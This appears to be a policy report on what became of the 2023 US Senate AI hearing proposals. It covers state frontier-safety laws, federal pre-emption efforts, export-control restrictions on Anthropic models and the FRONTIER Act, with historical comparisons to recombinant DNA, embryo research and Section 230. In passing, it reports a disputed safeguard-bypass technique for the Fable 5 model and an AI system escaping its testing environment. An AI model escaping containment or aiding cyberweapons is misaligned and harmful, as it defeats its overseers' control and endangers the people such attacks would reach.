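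Chip-export controls were closer to passing than any of these. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang testified publicly to a Senate committee 35 days later. By then the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Several chip bills had already been written and could be added to it, whereas in September supporters of frontier safety rules had no agreed text and no obvious bill to attach one to.

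Public opinion favours some action. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. To override a veto, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

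## What became of the 2023 proposals in American law

Witnesses and senators at the 2023 hearings made five main proposals: licensing, independent testing, public disclosure, developer liability and a new agency. By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of them. California had passed SB 53 and New York had passed the RAISE Act, both disclosure laws for the largest developers, and Illinois had passed a closely related law, SB 315.

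| Proposal | Main supporters in 2023 | Bills in Congress | Executive action | State law | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Altman, Smith, Bengio, Russell; Senator Graham | Hawley–Blumenthal risk evaluation bill (2025), in part | Export controls on two Anthropic models (June 2026) | None | No statute; informal federal control over some releases |
| Independent testing | Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio | Hawley–Blumenthal bill; FRONTIER Act (2026) | Voluntary testing agreements since 2024; accord on outside auditors (2026) | Audits in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed | Voluntary |
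| Public disclosure | Montgomery; Senator Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | 2023 order required private reports to government; rescinded in 2025 | SB 53; RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315 | In force in California; due in New York in January 2027 |
| Developer liability | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Bills on Section 230 (2023), product liability (2025) and hacking by AI agents (2026) | None | California's AB 316 removes one defence | No federal statute; existing state law applies |
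| New agency | Altman, Marcus, Bengio, Russell; Senator Welch | Digital Platform Commission Act (2023); Warner's safety board; FRONTIER Act's under secretary | Testing centre in the Commerce Department | New office in New York's financial regulator | No independent federal agency |

### Federal orders and bills to 2025

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal's last AI hearing of the year. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government on the training, their security measures and their safety test results. The public did not see these reports, and developers did not need permission to release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

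The order's threshold remained in use after the order ended. Altman had told senators that computing power would be the easiest measure, but the figure of 10^26 came from the order. SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act later used the same figure.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill, which has not passed, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. This requirement resembles the licensing in their 2023 framework but is weaker, because developers would have to submit their models for testing but would not have to achieve any particular result. The department would use what it learned to recommend permanent rules.

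The two senators' earlier bill, which would have denied AI companies Section 230 protection, failed in December 2023 when Cruz objected to Hawley's request for unanimous consent. In 2025 Durbin and Hawley proposed treating AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue the developers under product liability law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a newer bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. People can already sue under state law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

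The proposal for an agency shrank. Two days after Altman's first hearing, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced a bill for an independent commission to regulate digital platforms, now expanded to cover AI. By 2026 the leading bills gave the job to the Commerce Department, which already had a small testing centre, founded under Biden and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Trump. Using an existing department is quicker, but the president can fire the commerce secretary at will, and the secretary must also promote American business.

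### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions that someone else had spent at least $10 million developing or modifying.

The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to be able to turn off models they directly controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if those models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The bill would also have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This fell short of licensing, because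 the developer would have judged the risk first and the state could have gone to court afterwards.

Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the bill's opponents. The company argued that the federal government should make such rules. That position is compatible with Altman's earlier request to the Senate for a federal licence, but Congress was not close to creating one. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and obtained several, including the removal of a proposed state office for frontier models. It then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

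The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15. Support crossed the usual political lines, with Elon Musk backing the bill and Nancy Pelosi, a leading California Democrat, criticising it, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. The second objection was close to the argument for regulating uses that IBM's Christina Montgomery had made to senators in May 2023.

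### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group on frontier models. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. A governor can influence the advice he gets by choosing the experts. But this group published a draft in March 2025, took comments for three weeks and issued a final report in June, so outsiders could see and challenge its reasoning.

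The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and tests and report incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured evaluation by third parties. Wiener had introduced a new bill with a narrower aim, SB 53, in January, and he expanded it after the report came out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the result adopts key elements of the report.

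The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. The state Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (as amended) |
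|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write and follow one; publish a redacted copy | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
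| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the model's training cost | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Goodwin (2025), another law firm, calls SB 1047 the stricter version. The largest difference is that SB 1047 was meant to stop dangerous releases, while SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide what is safe. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement in September.

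Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain these changes. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The threshold remained partly because the working group considered computing power a reasonable starting point if legislators combined it with other measures. But the legislature mostly removed obligations that companies had fought, which suggests that industry resistance mattered more than the governor's argument about small models.

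Developers objected less this time. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they already met similar federal or European commitments. After the signing, OpenAI and Meta made broadly favourable statements. Many large developers already published safety plans, so for them the law mainly made a voluntary practice mandatory.

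### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its Assembly author, Alex Bores, had written a version closer to SB 1047. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Anthropic took no formal position at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Industry groups lobbied against it. In November 2025, Leading the Future, the political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helps finance, chose Bores's congressional campaign as its first target.

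Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language modelled on SB 53, removed the ban on risky releases and cut the penalties. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and added an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version, while asking for a federal law. A fund that an OpenAI co-founder was financing took a different position from the company, so legislators who relied only on public statements would have misjudged how much resistance they faced.

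The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A second state has now copied California's law, and companies have one set of definitions to follow in both states. This is some evidence against the claim that states will inevitably produce a patchwork of different rules, at least for frontier safety.

### Attempts to override state laws

The industry's main federal goal was pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

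Fewer senators opposed pre-emption than that vote suggests. Senator Blackburn, who had been negotiating a shorter version with Cruz, abandoned the deal the night before. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters had little reason to defend it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. House Republicans considered reviving the idea in that year's defence bill but gave up, as Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported. Blackburn, Hawley and Ron Johnson, all Republicans, had helped to block it.

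Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force must persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted in late November that neither the task force nor a related Federal Trade Commission proposal had yet produced such a ruling.

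Pressure on a state can affect its AI legislation without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Republican Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The lawsuits' effect is hard to isolate because the governor had wanted changes since 2024.

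On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the group chose its own assumptions. The better argument for a national standard is that companies should not have to satisfy fifty conflicting rules. This argument is stronger for age checks or labelling, where state rules do conflict, than for frontier safety plans.

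### Licensing by export control

Trump rejected licensing in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in the part of the order containing this invitation authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

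Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not apply this rule reliably to its users, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department's letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name. Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) calls the requirement the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

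The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. No independent body ruled on the dispute. According to Fortune (2026), the department relaxed the controls after about two weeks and Anthropic restored access.

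Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but doubtful in one respect. Export law clearly covers sending someone a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, but it is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server has received an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

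On 26 June OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress, which usually supports Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* also objects that no statute limits what the government may demand. It quotes an official who expected to use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the rules for the voluntary reviews were still secret in October.

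This system shares almost nothing with the licensing Altman described in 2023 except the power to stop a release. Altman wanted known thresholds, specific safety tests and independent auditors. Under the June action, a developer could not know in advance what standard its model had to meet. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set the standards and the procedure. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models, if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

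### The FRONTIER Act and pre-emption

The House bill that comes closest to doing this began as a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Twelve days later, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) wrote to Congress to object (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). Fiefia, who had signed the letter, later told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

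The sponsors split up the draft and introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties:

- Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and must report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit.
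- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate.

Under the bill, the government would license the assessors, not the models. The commerce secretary could still suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 90 days after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and could renew the order only after a new finding. The developer could challenge the order before the department and in federal court. Such an order would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That might prevent a repeat of the June action, although an administration could claim to be acting on other grounds.

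Officials could raise the thresholds without a new law, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models more cheaply, as DeepSeek's progress in 2025 suggested they might, Congress would have to amend the act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a risky model outweighed the danger.

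As introduced, the bill would have indefinitely barred states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a revised outline with "floor" pre-emption, which would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month and that Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

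A federal floor lets states respond to new risks, but someone has to decide which state laws are more protective. A state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it could uphold or strike down the state law depending on which duty it considered more important.

In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

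### How to tell whether a hearing caused a rule

Several kinds of evidence can connect a hearing to a later rule. Matching wording in the testimony and the rule is the most persuasive, especially if the wording is unusual, though both may have copied an older source. The order of events can rule out influence but cannot confirm it, since testimony cannot shape a bill that someone has already written. Participants may know why they acted, but they also tend to give flattering or convenient reasons. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar places that held no hearings.

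There is a strong case that the federal FRONTIER Act drew on California's SB 53. The California law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It covers unsupervised AI conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. The federal bill, which came later, uses nearly the same numbers and the same list of crimes. Its sponsors wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that many of the states' efforts "reflect serious work".

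Participants' accounts are less reliable. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, co-sponsor Erin Houchin linked the FRONTIER Act to an AI system that had escaped its testing environment "just this week". But the June draft already contained provisions for safety plans and audits, so the escape cannot explain them, though it may have won the bill some votes.

### Disclosure

Of the five proposals, disclosure has the most plausible link between the 2023 hearings and a law. Senator Blumenthal and most witnesses supported it, and states including California and New York later required it. All three witnesses in July 2023 also supported a duty to report serious failures, and California's SB 53 includes one.

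SB 53 centres on a published safety framework, in which a developer explains how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic published an early framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own. California's legislators thus appear to have turned existing company practice into law, as some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had predicted.

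Montgomery's proposal that companies disclose their training data has a closer match in AB 2013, a 2024 California law that requires developers to publish summaries of that data. But the idea was already circulating when she testified, since committees of the European Parliament had approved a similar duty five days earlier, on 11 May 2023.

The people who made SB 53 mostly credit the working group. In his signing statement, quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom gave another reason: "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Fiefia likewise told the December panel that states had acted because Congress had not. If they are right, the Senate contributed to the state laws mainly by not passing federal legislation.

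Comparing legislatures also gives little support to the idea that the hearings mattered. California passed SB 53 although its legislators heard the testimony only second-hand, while Congress heard it directly and passed nothing. No state offers a clean comparison, because legislators everywhere could watch or read about Altman's testimony. The hearings probably made disclosure more familiar and respectable, but there is no good evidence that SB 53 would have looked different without them.

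### Licensing

The hearings seem to have influenced the senators on licensing, but not the law. The sequence of events in 2023 suggests that testimony helped get licensing into the framework Blumenthal and Hawley published that September. Their 2025 bill kept the idea that a developer must satisfy the government's requirements before release.

The influence of Altman's testimony did not extend to the export controls of June 2026, which can be explained without it. The Commerce Department relied on export law and used none of the safety tests or auditors that the witnesses had proposed. Officials acted three years after the testimony and cited a specific, recent problem, the reported flaw in Fable's safeguards.

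### Party control and state initiative

Party control explains some of what happened. Democrats governed California and New York when those states passed their laws, and a Republican president revoked a Democratic president's order. But a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature had passed it, and a Republican administration then intervened in model releases more forcefully than Biden's had. In Utah, Republicans wrote the frontier bill and let it die, which the White House's opposition explains better than the state's party does.

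State legislators' own initiative explains the timing better. The trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) puts the number introduced by July 2026 at more than 1,800. With that many attempts, some state would probably have regulated frontier developers even without the Senate hearings. Persistent individuals also mattered. Wiener wrote both California bills, and in November voters elected him to the US House, where he plans to push for independently verified safety standards.

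The next state sessions will provide a better test. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia, now a state senator-elect, plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah. If several of those six states pass frontier laws and Utah again does not, party control will look more important than it does now. The initiative of individual legislators will look more important if Utah passes the bill despite the White House's objections.

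## Technologies that legislators took up early

Congress has enacted none of the main proposals from its 2023 AI hearings, but early attention to other technologies has had different results. In the United States in the 1970s, concern about gene splicing led to research guidelines but no federal statute. Britain's debate about embryo research led to a licensing law, and Congress's early interest in the internet led to legal protection for online companies.

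### Gene splicing and the pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), her instructor feared that the bacterium might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop. Berg postponed the experiment.

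As late as January 1977, nobody knew whether the danger was real. That month, the biochemist Maxine Singer told California legislators that no one had shown that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms (Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*).

The scientists themselves asked for rules. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel called for a worldwide pause in certain experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, to consider writing guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and replaced most of the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and scientists could add a second barrier by using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

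According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress later closed, the conference organisers wanted to discuss scientific risk and leave ethics aside, but a few invited lawyers raised ethical questions. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, held a half-day hearing two months after the conference. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private. His bill for a commission to study such breakthroughs passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017, *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*).

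Kennedy had engaged early, but the scientists had already defined the problem as one of laboratory safety and proposed a remedy. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, turned that remedy into detailed guidelines, which he issued on 23 June 1976 after a public hearing. He preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them more easily and scientists were more likely to accept them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

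The guidelines had two weaknesses. The NIH was setting limits on research that it also promoted, and it could enforce them only on researchers it funded. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. But when Fredrickson met about 30 industry representatives that June, they hesitated to promise compliance because they wanted to protect trade secrets.

### Cambridge and the federal bills

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, and it later extended the moratorium by three months. An activist group complained in Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

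The council also appointed a review board of residents, none of them research scientists. After studying the dispute for several months, the board recommended that the work continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra local safeguards, a workable answer close to the one the experts had chosen. In February 1977 the council rejected the mayor's proposal for a complete ban and then unanimously accepted the board's recommendation (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Despite the local rules, the biotechnology firm Biogen announced plans for a Cambridge facility in 1980 (McKibben 1980).

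Maryland, New York and several other cities also adopted rules, and some scientists began to want a national law. At a public forum in March 1977, after Fredrickson's talk *An Overview of the Role of NIH and Other Federal Agencies* (1977), the molecular geneticist Norton Zinder said he was surprised to find himself supporting federal legislation. He feared that different local rules would lead to "chaos, confusion, and ultimately to hypocrisy". AI companies now make an argument similar to Zinder's against state laws. Also in March 1977, a federal committee concluded that existing law could not cover all the research, especially in private laboratories.

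The bills in Congress on recombinant DNA ranged from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Four committees held extensive hearings in 1977. Kennedy's bill and a House bill cleared committee, but neither reached a floor vote, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The NIH had expanded its advisory committee, which made a new regulator seem less necessary. Scientists had also come to think the risk was smaller. Tests suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless, and infectious-disease experts who met in June 1977 found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, especially Kennedy's, and circulated reassuring reports, some still in draft. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to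 regulation, 137 scientists signed a letter against Kennedy's bill.

Some of these opponents had themselves raised the alarm, as Sullivan noted at the time. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, came to regret supporting the moratorium. Sam Altman similarly changed his mind about licensing AI. Both he and the scientists had an interest in their own freedom, but only the scientists could point to experiments that other people could check.

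### How the guidelines have fared

In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators accepted that legislation would probably not pass and asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to fill the gaps with his existing powers. Califano required that members of the public hold a fifth of the seats on the local committees that oversaw the research. He also added people with expertise in law, ethics and public health to the national committee. Congress did not pass a statute, but its pressure probably helped give outsiders a role in a system that scientists had designed largely for themselves.

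The NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. By July 1981 it had exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. No one has accidentally created a new epidemic pathogen in three decades of this research, according to the National Library of Medicine. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the national committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. He thinks the delay was prudent given what people knew in 1975, but faults the first guidelines for lacking a clear procedure for revision.

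This good record does not show that the guidelines would have contained a serious danger. No epidemic followed even after the NIH relaxed the rules, which suggests that the danger was small all along. Evidence on compliance is mixed. In 1980 a California doctor, Martin Cline, tried a recombinant DNA treatment on two patients without permission, and the NIH penalised him through his grants. But Yi reports that a University of California team broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Critics still object that Asilomar left out people who might have raised wider questions, such as what commercial biotechnology would do to universities.

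### Embryo research in Britain

Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and their colleagues reported in 1969 that they had fertilised human eggs outside the body. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused on ethical grounds to fund the work, but the researchers continued. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in July 1978, when British law barely regulated the technique, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

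Louise Brown's birth showed that IVF could produce a healthy child, but it left open what scientists should be allowed to do with embryos they did not implant. People disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and more experiments would not resolve that disagreement. Legislators therefore had less to gain by waiting for evidence than they did with recombinant DNA.

People who feared abuse of the technology pressed for rules, as did doctors and scientists who wanted to know what they were allowed to do. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It took evidence from hundreds of individuals and organisations, including scientists, patients' groups and religious bodies. Parliament engaged indirectly, since the committee worked for ministers and legislators debated its findings afterwards.

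The *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health and Social Security, 1984) recommended a statutory licensing body and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. People who thought research was wrong from fertilisation onwards could not accept this reasoning, but a limit counted in days is easy for laboratories to follow and for inspectors to check.

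Embryos also develop at the same pace from year to year, so legislators can leave a 14-day limit unchanged for decades, unlike a computing threshold for AI models.

Parliament nearly banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for the principle of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have done so, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. That year the Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a voluntary licensing authority, so practitioners accepted inspection before the law required it. The government consulted the public again in 1986 and published its plans in 1987. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research on embryos up to 14 days old.

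The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November, 12 years after Brown's birth. The Act made it a crime to create or keep embryos outside the body without a licence, and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to grant licences and inspect clinics and laboratories. Parliament might well have voted for a ban if the government had asked it to decide in 1985. The government began its inquiry early but waited to legislate, which gave scientists time to explain their work and MPs time to change their minds.

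Cave (2023), in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, concludes that the report has endured. The law remains in force, though Parliament widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001 and revised the Act in 2008. The authority has survived proposals to abolish it. In Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, an embryologist credits the 14-day rule with giving the field credibility, which suggests that a strict rule can benefit the people it restricts.

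Others dislike the compromise. Witnesses told a House of Lords committee in 2001 that it was hypocritical to profess respect for embryos and then destroy them, and Warnock came to regret her report's wording on this point, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?*. The limit also restricted scientists very little at first, because until 2016 they could not keep human embryos alive for nearly that long. Its early success is therefore weak evidence that researchers will accept a limit that stops work they are able to do.

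### The internet and Section 230

In May 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for defamatory messages a user had posted on one of its bulletin boards. The court reasoned that Prodigy acted like a publisher because it moderated posts. In 1991 another court had found that CompuServe, a rival that did not review its content, was not liable. Together the rulings made it safest for a company to leave everything up, just as parents and politicians were becoming alarmed about online pornography.

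Chris Cox, a Republican congressman from California, read about the Prodigy ruling on a plane, according to GBH's *Section 230* (2018). He and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill on 30 June, about five weeks after the decision (Lawfare). The bill prohibited treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protected services that removed objectionable material in good faith. Cox and Wyden were responding to a legal problem they could describe exactly, rather than trying to predict what the internet would become.

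Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had proposed a different approach that February. His Communications Decency Act made it a crime to knowingly send or show indecent material to minors online. The Senate voted 81 to 18 for a telecommunications bill that included it. In August the House voted 420 to 4 to add the Cox–Wyden proposal to its own version.

Congress kept both the indecency provisions and Section 230 in the Telecommunications Act, which became law on 8 February 1996, less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling. According to the negotiators' report, reproduced in Goldman's *47 USC 230’s Legislative History*, one purpose of Section 230 was to overrule that decision. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the main indecency provisions as a violation of free speech but left Section 230 in place, so companies kept its protection without the restrictions Congress had meant to combine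 with it.

People still disagree about whether this was a good law. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee credited it with enabling sites that depend on users' contributions, such as Wikipedia, eBay and Yelp. Cox (2020) defends the law he wrote, but notes that sponsors of bills to amend it think courts and large platforms have distorted its purpose. Graw Leary (2024) stressed in testimony to Congress that legislators had wanted to protect children. All of them appeal to what Congress intended in 1995, when it was thinking about bulletin boards and could not have considered today's social media.

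Congress first narrowed the protection significantly in 2018, for cases involving sex trafficking. By then, large companies and many of their users relied on the law. Cox (2022), in *Section 230 Retrospective*, points out that people who value controversial speech and people who want platforms to moderate responsibly both oppose changing it. Some of its critics think platforms remove too much and others think they remove too little, so a majority for "reform" may not be a majority for any particular bill. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, except that the law became entrenched along with the technology.

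### How well the comparisons fit AI

| | Recombinant DNA | Embryo research | Early internet | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Mostly federally funded laboratories | Clinics and laboratories in one country | Many companies, with easy entry | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Speed | 5 years from first alarm to guidelines | 12 years from first birth to Act | Under 9 months from ruling to law | About 3 years from popular chatbots to autonomous agents |
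| Money | Mainly public grants at first | Modest | A young industry | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Willingness to pause | Yes, for about seven months | No, but practitioners accepted voluntary licensing | Nobody proposed one | Calls to slow down, but no general halt |

Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA research in that a few organisations matter most. But the NIH's power came from funding research. Fredrickson estimated in 1977 that federal agencies were responsible for at least 90% of American recombinant DNA research, so scientists who ignored the NIH's guidelines could lose the funding their careers depended on. The nearest equivalent of those guidelines in AI is the White House accord of September 2026, but frontier developers raise their money privately and have no grants to lose if they ignore it.

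A licensing law like Britain's applies no matter who pays for the work, so it is the better precedent for regulating private companies. But it is easier to apply to embryos than to AI models, because an inspector can visit the laboratory where the embryos are kept. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, a regulator can't recall the copies. Licensing would therefore have to apply before release, and perhaps before training.

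The British timetable would be hard to repeat for AI. Parliament could take 12 years partly because embryo research moved slowly enough that the question in 1990 was much the same as in 1978. A committee that began studying chatbots in 2023 and reported two years later would have had to add a chapter on autonomous agents. Congress acted much faster on the internet, but the services it wrote a rule for still changed soon afterward.

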